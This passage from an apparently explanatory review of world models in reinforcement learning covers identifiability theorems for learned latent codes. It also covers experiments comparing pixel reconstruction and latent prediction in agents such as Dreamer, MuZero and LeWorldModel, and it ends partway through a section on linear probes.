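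To check how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, the type that Ha and Schmidhuber used, with six methods meant to give each variable its own number in the code. The training pictures came from seven simple data sets whose true variables were known. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the codes separated the variables. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. None of the label-free measures tested, including reconstruction error, reliably identified the runs that separated the variables well. Better separation also didn't reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples, although few of the codes were well separated.

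### What time adds

In these counterexamples, observations are separate draws in no particular order. An agent sees observations in sequence, which rules out many false explanations. If two variables are independent over time, the present value of one is also independent of the other's past values. A pair of variables from a false explanation can be independent at any one moment and still fail this test.

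Hyvärinen and colleagues review several proofs built on this idea. Some require each variable to depend on its own past in a suitable way. Others require the variables' distributions to change between periods, so that each period adds further constraints. A label can replace the period if it affects the variables strongly enough, as a patient's identity might in medical data. The proofs usually guarantee that the code recovers each variable separately, but in an unknown order and with its scale stretched in an unknown way.

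### A code that must be a rotation of the world

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proved the first result of this kind for a JEPA. Balestriero and LeCun introduced LeJEPA in 2025. Its loss has two parts. One pulls together the codes of two related observations, such as successive frames. The other is the bell-curve penalty that LeWorldModel also uses.

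The theory covers worlds that meet three conditions:

- Independence: the world variables are independent, and each one changes without regard to the others.
- Stationarity: the variables have the same distribution in both observations.
- Additive noise: a variable's next value is some function of its present value plus an independent random amount.

The main theorem also assumes that the variables follow standard bell curves and that each moves according to

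s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where s is the present value, s′ the next one, η fresh noise from a standard bell curve, and ρ the correlation between successive values, which is the same for every variable. The encoder must have as many numbers in its code as the world has variables, N, and its codes must follow the standard bell curve exactly. Under these conditions the average squared distance between successive codes is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. The encoder reaches this minimum only if its code is z = Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

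The key step compares straight and curved features. Each number in the code has a variance of one, so the average squared difference between its successive values is 2 minus twice their correlation. With ρ = 0.9, a feature equal to a world variable keeps the correlation of 0.9 and costs 0.20. For a feature based on the square of the variable, we can square the formula above:

s′² = ρ²s² + 2ρ√(1 − ρ²) sη + (1 − ρ²)η²

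Only the first term on the right is correlated with s², so the correlation between successive squares is ρ², or 0.81, and the loss is 0.38. A product of two world variables has the same correlation and loss, and each additional degree multiplies the correlation by 0.9.

| Feature | Correlation between successive values | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: s | 0.900 | 0.20 |
| Half linear, half quadratic (by variance) | 0.855 | 0.29 |
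| Quadratic: (s² − 1)/√2 | 0.810 | 0.38 |
| Cubic: (s³ − 3s)/√6 | 0.729 | 0.54 |

Any curvature in the features therefore raises the loss, so the best features are weighted sums of the world variables. The features must also be uncorrelated and have a variance of one, so the weights must form a rotation.

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Among worlds that meet the three conditions, the best code is guaranteed to be linear only if the variables follow a bell curve. In other worlds, the most stable feature of a variable still always increases as the variable does, but not in a straight line. The feature is linear only if the slope of the logarithm of the variable's probability density is linear too. The logarithm is then a downward parabola, which makes the distribution a bell curve, the one distribution on which the linear methods fail.

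Real training never reaches the exact minimum, and a further theorem bounds the damage. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, and let ε measure how far the codes are from being uncorrelated with a variance of one. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), the average squared error of the recovered variables, added up over all of them, is at most

D + (ε + D)²

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.1, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.14. With ρ = 0.99 and the same δ and ε, the bound is about 1.9, nearly the total variance of a world with two variables. If successive frames barely differ, the loss must be much closer to its minimum for the bound to be informative.

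Their last theorem concerns planning. A rotation preserves distances, so a planner that scores actions by distance to a goal will compute the same scores and choose the same actions whether it uses the code or the true variables. This assumes that the agent correctly predicts how each action changes the code, which it still has to learn to do.

Klindt and colleagues verified the proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematics, taking some standard results as given. In simulated worlds that met the assumptions, they recovered as many as 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999. R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative for one worse than always guessing the average. Adding a predictor, which LeJEPA lacks but world models need, made almost no difference in a test with eight variables.

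### The same arm with two kinds of data

Klindt and colleagues then trained encoders on pictures of Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, from two sources. For the first, they drew pairs of joint angles from the bell-curve process in the theorem and rendered them as pictures. For the second, they took pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm.

| Training pairs | R², angles to code | R², code to angles |
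|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve samples, ρ = 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bell-curve samples, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Policy, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 and −0.03 |
| Policy, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.78 |
| Policy, 16 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.63 and 0.87 |
| Policy, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 and 0.77 |

(For the policy data, the last column gives each joint separately.)

With the policy's data, the true angles never explained more than half of the variation in the code. The code still held much information about the angles for most spacings, and a linear probe could predict one joint's angle with an R² of 0.87. But the rest of the code was not a linear function of the angles, so the code as a whole was far from a rotation of them. In a planning test, the encoder trained on bell-curve samples worked about as well as using the true angles, while the one trained on the policy's data led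 to worse paths.

The arm and the rendering were the same, so the difference came from the data. A policy that is good at reaching targets stays within a narrow range of poses, and Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. This is hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, where an agent's data tend to narrow as it gets better at its task.

The experiment doesn't isolate a cause, because the policy's data broke several assumptions at once. The angles didn't follow bell curves, they wrapped around at the joint limits, and one joint changed more slowly than the other. Unequal speeds could do harm on their own. If one variable's successive values have a correlation of 0.99 and another's 0.8, the square of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.98. An encoder that only has to keep its features uncorrelated would do better to include that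 square than the fast variable. This may partly explain why, at a spacing of one frame, a linear probe could read nothing about the faster joint from the code. An agent also couldn't easily collect the bell-curve data itself, since Klindt and colleagues set the angles directly instead of moving the arm.

They say that whether real-world variables follow bell curves is "unknowable from observations alone." They defend the assumption by arguing that the quantities that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a bell curve. They describe this as an argument, not as evidence. Their main theorem describes the best possible encoder with unlimited data. It doesn't show how much data training needs or whether training will find that encoder.

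Many useful concepts do not fit the theorem's assumptions. Some are discrete, such as whether a cup is upright or tipped over, or how many monsters are in a room. Others depend on each other, as a car's speed depends on the bend in the road. The theorem holds for smooth, independent quantities, such as joint angles sampled in the right way, but it doesn't cover most of what people would call concepts.

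### Separating the cup from the knife

Even a perfect rotation can mix unrelated things. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a nearby knife. Suppose the two numbers in its code are

z₁ = (cup + knife)/√2 and z₂ = (cup − knife)/√2

A linear probe can recover both positions exactly, and a planner that uses distances is unaffected. But a controller that lowers z₁ by 10 units and leaves z₂ alone will move both the cup and the knife about 7 units to the left. Moving only the cup requires changing both numbers by the right amounts, which can't be inferred from the code or from the distribution of codes, because that distribution is the same after any rotation.

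Zheng and colleagues instead look at which observations each variable affects, which they call its footprint. Suppose the cup's position affects three observations and the knife's affects two others. A code that stores each position in a separate number has five links between its numbers and the observations. In the mixed code, both numbers affect all five observations, making ten links. DSReg (dependency-sparsity regularization) therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest links.

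This works if no two variables have the same footprint, a condition that Zheng and colleagues call structural diversity. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. If the lighting affects ten observations and the cup affects three of those ten, separate numbers have 13 links and mixed ones have 20. But if two variables both affect the same three observations, there are six links either way, so counting links doesn't identify the right rotation. Zheng and colleagues proved that under structural diversity, if the effects of different variables on an observation don't cancel exactly, the rotation with the fewest links recovers every variable, except for its sign and the order of the variables.

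DSReg can start from a trained encoder. It samples codes, estimates how the observations change around each one, and searches for the rotation that minimises the total size of these effects. Total size is easier to minimise than the number of links, though minimising it could in principle give a different rotation. DSReg needs no decoder or labels. In tests with encoders trained on rendered scenes, it separated the variables about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. When Zheng and colleagues gave two variables identical footprints, the method failed to separate them, as the theory predicts.

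DSReg starts from a code that is already a linear function of the world variables, so it depends on the same assumptions about the world as the LeJEPA theorem. Zheng and colleagues tested it only on simulated and rendered data, not on a physical robot. With raw pixels, the condition on footprints may also be harder to meet than the cup and knife example suggests, because a variable's footprint includes every pixel it can affect in any state of the world. If a cup can stand anywhere on a table, its horizontal and vertical positions affect largely the same pixels. If a knife can also go anywhere on the table, its position affects largely the same pixels as the cup's.

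### Actions that vary enough

Another way to separate the variables is to act on the world. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) models a world in which the next value of each variable depends on some of the previous values, the action, and its own independent noise. The training objective rewards accurate forecasts of the next code, as well as codes that spread out and so keep information.

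They proved that if the actions affect the world in enough different ways, the best encoder recovers every variable separately, though on a stretched scale and in an unknown order. A world with d variables needs 2d + 1 actions whose patterns of effects are not combinations of one another, which means five actions for two variables and 65 for 32. No variable has to follow a bell curve, but the observation must determine the full state. The proof resembles the earlier ones that rely on changing conditions, with actions supplying the changes. If steering and braking affect heading and speed in different ways, a mixture of heading and speed will respond to both, and the pattern of responses will show that it is a mixture.

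When the noise follows a bell curve, the condition can hold only if the actions change how noisy each variable is, as well as its average. An action that pushes the car further to the left without changing the uncertainty isn't enough for the proof. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, recovery of the hidden variables worsened when actions could change only the averages or only the noise.

To score the codes, they paired each number in a code with the variable it matched best and averaged the correlations. Their method scored 0.857 with five different actions in the simulated world and 0.959 with fifty. When they hid some of the observed quantities, so that the observation no longer determined the state, the score fell as low as 0.531.

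A learned code can be true in the sense that the state can be recovered from it, without being true in the sense that each of its numbers matches one variable. Liu and colleagues found an example when they tested a rival JEPA-style model in a visual control environment. A non-linear decoder could read the true state from the model's code with an R² of 0.989, but the same code scored only 0.485 when they matched its numbers to the variables one by one.

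### Getting the motion right

Most of these theorems concern the encoder, not the forecasts. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) try to learn the encoder and the predictor together. Their encoder takes three successive frames so that the code can contain speeds. The predictor outputs the code's rate of change, which the model adds to the current code to get the next one. During training the model forecasts 10 to 40 steps ahead from its own earlier forecasts, so small errors that build up add to the loss.

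They trained the model on frames from random actions, without reward, and then used it to steer three simulated systems towards a goal given as a picture. In the table, the first measure is the R² between a model's forecast one second ahead and the code its encoder later produced. A collapsed encoder could score well on that, so the second measure is how often the forecast was closer to the correct future than to 512 wrong ones. The last three columns give reward, out of a maximum of 1,000.

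| Model | Forecast R² | Correct future | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.52 | 53% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.16 | 12% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| world2vec | 0.98 | 71% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which both train on reward, did well on all three tasks even though their forecasts were much poorer. High reward is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts well.

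Schmidt and colleagues also checked whether encoders from separate training runs matched up to a linear transformation. The world2vec encoders matched closely, with an R² of about 0.96, compared with 0.43 for DreamerV3's. But a close match doesn't show that encoders represent the world correctly. LeWorldModel's encoders matched most closely of all, at 0.995, while its forecasts one second ahead had an R² of zero.

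World2vec did not solve CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, from pictures, but it did when Schmidt and colleagues replaced the pictures with scrambled versions of the true positions and angles. They describe their environments as relatively simple. They also don't expect the code to be a linear function of the true state in systems without noise, because the states then vary too little in some directions. A separate test on 71 simulated chaotic systems supports this explanation. The code recovered the true state with a typical R² of about 0.8 without noise and 0.98 with the strongest noise. Noise improved recovery even though it made the systems harder to forecast, which fits its role in the LeJEPA theorem.

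### Arguing from behaviour

Other theorems start from what an agent can do, however it was trained. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. For example, a driver might choose a speed before each bend while researchers change how often it rains or whether the warning lights work, and tell the driver what they changed. If the driver's choices stay close to the best possible under every change, the researchers can work out from those choices alone which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. The reconstruction is exact for a perfect driver and gets less accurate as the driver's choices get worse.

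That proof assumes that the agent's decision affects its score but no other variables, which is unrealistic for driving. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan have since extended the result to decisions that do affect them. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act over many steps and can pursue many different goals, and its proof shows how to extract an agent's world model. To estimate how likely the agent thinks a skid is when it brakes on ice, we offer it a choice between two goals for its next 100 attempts, either at most k skids or more than k. Its first action has to signal which goal it is pursuing. If it switches goals at around k = 30, it is acting as though the probability of a skid is about 30%. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole transition model, with an error that shrinks as the agent becomes more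 reliable and can handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that no such extraction is possible in general for agents that only look one step ahead.

These results support the claim that broad competence requires knowledge of how the world works. They complement Grimm and colleagues' theorem that only a perfect model remains value equivalent for every policy and value function. But both assume that the variables are already known, and the 2025 proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state. Neither addresses how an encoder finds those variables in pixels.

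The model that these proofs recover is also a summary of the agent's choices. It could be spread across the encoder, memory and controller in a form that no linear probe could read, rather than exist as a separate part of the agent. An agent that can handle any driving goal must know in some sense how likely a skid is, but its latent code might not contain a number for it. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned their rewards on one fixed task at a time, so the theorems don't imply that they have even this kind of knowledge.

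## Experiments that change the training objective

Researchers can test which part of an agent's training produced a high score by keeping the agent and its tasks the same and changing only what its latent code has to predict. Several groups have done this with Dreamer, whose loss combines reconstruction with reward prediction.

### Blocking one signal at a time

A neural network learns by tracing each error back to the parameters that contributed to it and adjusting them. Researchers can block the signals that carry these errors back, called gradients, at any point in the network. Hafner and colleagues tested two versions of DreamerV3 with different gradients blocked on 14 varied tasks. In one, gradients from the decoder could not reach the code, so the decoder still learned to draw pictures, but its errors no longer changed what the code contained. In the other, they blocked the gradients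 that came from predicting reward and value.

Dreamer depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients. The reward and value gradients also helped, but only on some tasks. Hafner and colleagues published the results as learning curves and gave no number for the size of the difference. They note that earlier agents often learned from reward alone, and suggest that future versions could first train on data without rewards.

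An encoder that learns only from reward has little to learn from during most of the Minecraft task. An agent can reach at most 12 rewarded milestones in an episode of up to 36,000 steps, while every step brings a new image of 12,288 numbers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Dreamer's code needs a richer source of information than reward. It doesn't show that the source has to be pixels, because Hafner and colleagues didn't replace reconstruction with another training signal.

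### Replacing pixels with codes

Hauri and Zenke did replace it. They used Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with 22 achievements. The Crafter score rewards unlocking a wide range of achievements. It averages ln(1 + s) over the achievements, where s is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks each one, and converts the result back to a percentage. Raising an achievement's success rate from 0 to 1% adds 0.69 to the sum, while raising it from 90 to 100% adds only 0.10.

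Their agent, Dreamer-CDP, is DreamerV3 with latent prediction instead of reconstruction. The encoder first turns the picture into a list of continuous numbers, uₜ, and then turns that list into Dreamer's discrete code. A small network predicts the next list from the hidden state, before the next picture arrives. The new loss is

−cos(sg(uₜ₊₁), ûₜ₊₁)

where û is the prediction. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. As in Dreamer's own loss, sg holds the target fixed, so only the prediction moves. Hauri and Zenke also gave the predictors a higher learning rate, so that they could keep up with the encoder as it changed.

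Two earlier agents had also removed Dreamer's decoder. DreamerPro sorts pictures into clusters and predicts the cluster of an altered copy of each picture. MuDreamer predicts the action that led to the current state and the value of that state.

| Agent | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5% ± 1.6 | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| The same without reconstruction | 3.2% ± 1.2 | – |
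| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% ± 2.1 | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward gradients blocked | 12.7% ± 1.6 | – |
| Dreamer-CDP, no dynamics or representation terms | 6.3% ± 1.9 | – |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% ± 2.6 | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7% ± 0.5 | – |

Latent prediction fully made up for the drop in performance from removing the decoder. It probably did no more than that, since the difference between 16.2% and 14.5% could be chance (p = 0.10) and DreamerV3 collected more reward in total. The figures for DreamerV3 and DreamerPro also come from earlier publications, not new runs. Changing the replay scheme, which determines what past experience the agent trains on, had a larger effect than changing the objective, and brought DreamerV3 to 19.4%.

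The 12.7% score is the most relevant to whether the code holds useful concepts. In that version, reward did not influence the code through the reward predictor, yet the agent kept most of its performance. The encoder learned much of what it needed for the game by predicting its own future codes, without learning from the game's goals.

Dreamer without a decoder scores 3.2%, even though its dynamics and representation terms still train a kind of latent prediction. These terms don't force the encoder to keep much, because a code that leaves out most of the image is easy to predict. But the score without them is only 6.3%, so they are still necessary, probably because the actor learns from the predictions they train.

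### Small objects and moving backgrounds

The main objection to reconstruction is that small objects contribute little to a squared error over pixels, and Crafter does not test this directly. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for it in *R2-Dreamer* by shrinking the important objects in five simulated control tasks. They reduced a pole to one twentieth of its width, a ball to one twelfth of its size, a moving point to one sixth, and the targets for two robot limbs to a half and a third. A target a third as wide has a ninth of the area, so its share of the pixel error falls about ninefold, but the reward depends on it as much as before.

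R2-Dreamer has no decoder. A single layer turns Dreamer's state into a guess at the encoder's output for the same picture. Training then looks at the correlation Cᵢⱼ between the i-th number in the guess and the j-th number in the output, across a batch of pictures, and minimises

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + 0.0005 × Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum is lowest when every number in the guess matches its counterpart. The second penalises numbers that repeat one another. If an output had 1,000 numbers that all carried the same information, the first sum could be zero, but the second part would be about 500.

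On the five tasks with shrunken objects, R2-Dreamer did substantially better than DreamerV3 and the other agents. In the task with the smaller arm target, Morihira and colleagues also covered parts of the picture to find out which parts affected each agent's choices. R2-Dreamer's choices depended mostly on the area around the target, while the other agents' depended on a more diffuse area. R2-Dreamer performed about as well as the others on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. It took 4.4 hours to train for a million steps, compared with 7.0 hours for the same code with a decoder.

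Even without a decoder, an agent's code can lose small objects. Many decoder-free agents avoid collapse by training on randomly shifted copies of each picture, but when Morihira and colleagues added such shifts to R2-Dreamer, its scores on these tasks fell significantly. R2-Dreamer's loss also gives the target no extra weight. Reward and value still shape the code, and they probably have more influence when the code doesn't also have to reconstruct thousands of pixels.

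*FOCUS* (2025) found the corresponding weakness in Dreamer's reconstructions of robot scenes. Small objects, such as a can or a banana, often appeared as vague clouds, especially when they had little contrast with the background.

A moving background creates the opposite problem, since it fills much of the picture but doesn't matter. A decoder has to reproduce it, even though it doesn't help in working out which action the agent took. Early evidence of this came from MuDreamer, which Maxime Burchi and Radu Timofte introduced in 2024. According to Hauri and Zenke, it performed about as well as Dreamer on standard benchmarks and better on scenes with naturalistic backgrounds.

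The same objective did poorly in Crafter, which Hauri and Zenke attribute to a comparatively weak action signal. An approaching monster is very important to the player, but it is not a result of the player's last action, so training a code to recover actions does little to make it represent the monster. Morihira and colleagues have not yet tested R2-Dreamer with moving backgrounds.

### Looking one step ahead

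R2-Dreamer's loss applies to the current picture, which may not be enough when an agent has to remember things it can no longer see. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, used nearly the same loss but moved the target one step into the future. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, adds a small transformer network that predicts the encoder's output for the next picture from the whole sequence of states and actions so far.

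Bredis and colleagues tested NE-Dreamer on four tasks in which an agent explores rooms in first person and has to remember their layout and contents. Each agent had 12 million parameters and 50 million steps of experience. NE-Dreamer scored far higher than DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro. When they kept the transformer but moved the target back to the present picture, almost all of the gain disappeared. Removing the transformer also cut the scores sharply.

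They then froze the trained codes and taught a separate decoder to turn them into pictures. The object that mattered for the task stayed in the picture from one step to the next with NE-Dreamer's codes, but sometimes appeared and then faded with those from Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, although nothing in the scene had changed. A code that drops an object that is still there is missing something close to a basic concept, that things persist.

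These results favour predicting the future over reproducing the present, but they don't establish that decoders are worse. NE-Dreamer has a transformer and DreamerV3 doesn't, so the two agents differ in architecture as well as objective. Separating these effects would require testing an agent with both a transformer and a decoder. The agents were also smaller than the usual DreamerV3, which has 200 million parameters. On 20 standard control tasks, where most agents already score close to the maximum, NE-Dreamer and DreamerV3 did about equally well.

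### MuZero and the cost of a new task

MuZero, which DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in 2020, trains its model without reconstructing pixels or predicting latent targets. Its encoder turns recent observations into a hidden state. A second network takes this state and an action and outputs the next hidden state and a reward. A third network uses the hidden state to predict a value and a set of promising actions. During training, the model runs several steps ahead, and the loss compares only its rewards, values and action choices with those from actual play and search. The hidden state can contain anything, as long as these three predictions are accurate.

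This is enough for very strong play. On 57 Atari games, Hafner and colleagues report a median score of 693% of a human gamer's for MuZero and 830% for DreamerV3, with the same amount of experience. MuZero scored far higher than DreamerV3 in some games, including Beam Rider (201,154 to 37,073), and far lower in others, including Private Eye (100 to 26,432).

The agents differ in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of the training objective. In Freeway, where rewards are rare, MuZero scored 0 and DreamerV3 scored 34, but PPO, a standard algorithm that also learns only from reward and has no world model, scored 33. This result casts doubt on the idea that a model trained only on reward learns too little in Private Eye, where rewards are also rare.

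A MuZero-style agent can also gain from latent prediction. EfficientZero, a later variant, adds a loss that trains it to predict its own future codes. With two hours of play per game, it averaged 190% of the human score, compared with 125% for DreamerV3. The comparison is inexact because EfficientZero used a different configuration of the games.

Jinke He and colleagues found in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023) that MuZero's learned model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those that had produced its training data. Value equivalence allows for such errors, and MuZero trains only on data from its own past play. This weakness limits how much planning can help, since planning is meant to improve on the agent's current policy.

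A new task is a bigger change than a new policy. Suppose the driving game starts rewarding the car for slowing down at red flags beside the road, which never affected the score before. Training on the old rewards did not require the code to include the flags. If the encoder dropped them, retraining the value network won't help, because its input no longer contains them. The encoder would have to be retrained on pictures and the new rewards.

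The other objectives don't guarantee that the latent code keeps the flags either, but they make it more likely. Reconstruction would keep them if they covered enough pixels. Latent prediction might keep them because a flag that stays in view is easy to predict and helps distinguish one stretch of road from another. For a single task, a value-equivalent code may still be the best choice, but the concepts it keeps depend on the rewards during training.

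### Planning towards a picture

LeWorldModel, the JEPA that combines a prediction loss with a bell-curve penalty, uses neither a decoder nor rewards. Maes and colleagues trained it on recorded episodes from four environments: a dot moving between two rooms, the two-joint arm Reacher, an agent pushing a T-shaped block into place, and a robot arm moving a cube. To plan, they drew 300 random action sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted final codes were closest to the goal's code, and drew new sequences similar to those 30. They repeated this for 10 to 30 rounds.

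The LeWorldModel paper compares its model with two other latent-prediction models. DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder pretrained on about 124 million images, while PLDM learns from scratch with a seven-term loss. LeWorldModel had the highest success rates on the block and Reacher tasks. DINO-WM was slightly better on the cube task, and both other models were better on the two-room task. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. None of the three learns by reconstruction, so these results are better evidence about how to predict codes than about whether to prefer codes to pixels.

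Maes and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the codes. The table gives the correlation between the probe's prediction and the true value.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot's position (two rooms) | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.824 |
| Block's position | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.997 |
| Block's angle | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.979 |
| Robot hand's position (cube) | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.996 |
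| Robot hand's direction (cube) | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.828 |
| Joint velocity (cube) | 0.095 | 0.115 | 0.763 |

Probes recovered positions almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's codes but did poorly on which way the robot's hand was facing. A non-linear probe did little better than a linear one on the hand's direction, reaching 0.213, so the codes seem to lack most of this information rather than hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Maes and colleagues later trained a decoder to visualise the codes, and it also reproduced the overall scene correctly but not the angle of the hand. Low scores for velocity are less surprising, because the encoder receives one picture at a time. DINO-WM's higher velocity score may arise because some poses tend to occur with some speeds in the recordings.

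The two-room results show that a code can be readable without being useful for planning. The dot's position could be read from LeWorldModel's code as accurately as from PLDM's and, with a linear probe, much more accurately than from DINO-WM's, but LeWorldModel had the lowest planning success of the three. Maes and colleagues infer that the problem lies in the forecasts or the planning procedure rather than the code. They also suggest that the bell-curve penalty is poorly suited to such a simple world, because it spreads the codes across many dimensions when the dot's position needs only two.

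### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events and measuring how long they look. Researchers can test a world model in a similar way by measuring its surprise, the gap between what it predicted and what came next. Maes and colleagues edited recordings from three of their environments so that an object either jumped to a random place or suddenly changed colour. LeWorldModel's surprise rose significantly at the jumps in all three environments, but its smaller rise at the colour changes was not significant.

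Maes and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to physics than to appearance. It could also be a blind spot, because real objects don't suddenly change colour either, and a traffic light's colour matters more to a driver than its exact position.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare training objectives. Their model, V-JEPA, learned from ordinary video by predicting the codes of hidden regions. It distinguished possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, with accuracy well above chance. Models that predicted the hidden pixels scored much closer to chance, as did language models that can process video. Even a V-JEPA trained on one week of video did better than chance.

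This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can learn a general concept from latent prediction, here that objects continue to exist and keep their shape. The difference may be partly due to the measure. A pixel model's error includes every texture it predicted wrongly, so a missing object may hardly affect the total. If so, the pixel model could represent more about objects than its error shows.

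The advantage has limits. IntPhys 2, which Bordes, Garrido and colleagues released in 2025, uses more varied and realistic synthetic scenes. Most models they tested scored at about chance, while people were nearly perfect. The models' knowledge from video was therefore much less general than people's understanding of the same principles.

### Six encoders for one robot

In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared six frozen encoders by training a separate world model on top of each. All the world models used the same network design and the same recordings of about 60,000 demonstrations by a real robot arm. Three of the encoders had learned mainly by rebuilding pixels. The researchers call the other three semantic. V-JEPA 2.1 had learned by latent prediction, Web-DINO by matching different views of an image, and SigLIP 2 by matching images with text.

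They tested each world model in two main ways. First, they let OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, act inside the world model, and had two vision-language models judge from the generated video whether OpenVLA had completed its task. Second, they gave the world model a start and an end from a real recording and searched for the actions whose predicted result best matched the end. The action error measures how far those actions were from the robot's actual actions.

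| Encoder | Type | Success inside the model | Action error, 1 step | Action error, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Pixels | 16.9% | 0.111 | 0.612 |
| VA-VAE | Pixels | 17.5% | 0.097 | 0.543 |
| Cosmos | Pixels | 24.4% | 0.112 | 0.661 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Semantic | 34.4% | 0.084 | 0.424 |
| Web-DINO | Semantic | 21.2% | 0.090 | 0.474 |
| SigLIP 2 | Semantic | 32.5% | 0.082 | 0.523 |

The semantic encoders were better on average in every column, although Web-DINO had a lower success rate than Cosmos. Pixel-trained encoders did well on measures of image quality, so those measures are a poor guide for choosing a robot's world model. Irrelevant objects also affected the semantic models less. In a smaller set of tests, these objects reduced the success rate from 60% to 57.5% with V-JEPA 2.1 and from 37.5% to 28.7% with the VAE.

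The success rates need some caution because success inside a model may only mean that the model makes the task too easy. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agents, for example, scored almost perfectly inside a learned model that was wrong about the game. The action errors are better evidence because they compare the model with what the robot did.

The size of the codes explains part of the difference in action errors. The semantic encoders use more than 1,000 numbers for each patch of the picture, while the pixel encoders use 16 or 32. When Nilaksh and colleagues compressed the semantic codes to 96 numbers per patch, success inside the model stayed the same or rose, but the four-step action errors increased to between 0.531 and 0.548, about the same as VA-VAE's. The compressed codes kept their advantage at one step.

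With a larger world model, the VAE and Cosmos closed some of the gap in success but not the gap in action errors. Nilaksh and colleagues think the larger models generate better images, which helps OpenVLA, but still represent the effects of actions less well. The encoders also differ in training data and architecture, so the study is more useful for choosing an existing encoder than for measuring the effect of the objective alone.

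### Does a world model need a decoder?

LeCun has long argued that predicting pixels wastes a model's capacity on unpredictable or irrelevant details. In the LeWorldModel paper, he and his co-authors write that a JEPA should instead capture the features most relevant to predicting what comes next. However, Eric Xing and colleagues argue in *Critiques of World Models* (2025) that a model without reconstruction loses its tie to observations. If a model is trained to predict its own codes, a low loss may show only that those codes are consistent with one another, whereas a decoder has to reconstruct what the camera recorded.

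The experiments with shrunken objects and naturalistic backgrounds support LeCun's claim. So does the six-encoder study, subject to the reservations about code size and training data. On standard tasks, the evidence that reconstruction wastes capacity is weaker. Dreamer-CDP, R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer removed reconstruction and mostly matched DreamerV3, but their scores should have been higher if reconstruction had been using up capacity the agent needed. The clearest drawback of reconstruction on those tasks is the computing time it takes.

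Dreamer's fall to 3.2% in Crafter shows that the danger Xing and colleagues identified is real. But observations still constrain the successful decoder-free agents, because each target comes from encoding a real picture and other parts of the training keep the codes from collapsing. This constraint is weaker than a decoder's because it requires different pictures to have different codes without determining which differences survive. LeWorldModel, for example, lost the direction of the robot's hand. A decoder can also miss details, since an object can be so small that leaving it out barely changes the error.

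The dispute is least settled for tasks that depend on fine visual detail. Hafner and colleagues note that an agent can ignore much of a complex scene, while in games with simple graphics a few pixels may decide the outcome. Earlier world models needed different settings for the two cases. Bredis and colleagues say they don't know whether latent prediction can match reconstruction when a task depends on such detail.

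R2-Dreamer's results are encouraging for latent prediction, but the small objects in its tests were directly relevant to the reward during training. A harder test would use a detail that matters only in a later task, such as a dashboard warning light that never affected the score during training. Neither reward nor squared pixel error would do much to make the encoder keep the light, and latent prediction would do so only if the light helped predict what came next.

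## What researchers find when they look inside the latent codes

Researchers can check directly whether an encoder has kept something like that warning light, because they can read every number in the code. The numbers have no labels, so to find out what they stand for, researchers train a small predictor on the code, or change the code and watch how the model's output changes.

### What a probe can show

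To train a linear probe for the car's speed, researchers run the frozen encoder on several thousand frames whose true speed they know. The probe's prediction is w · z + b, where z is the code, w the list of weights and b a constant. Fitting chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (speed − w · z − b)² + α‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to fit noise.

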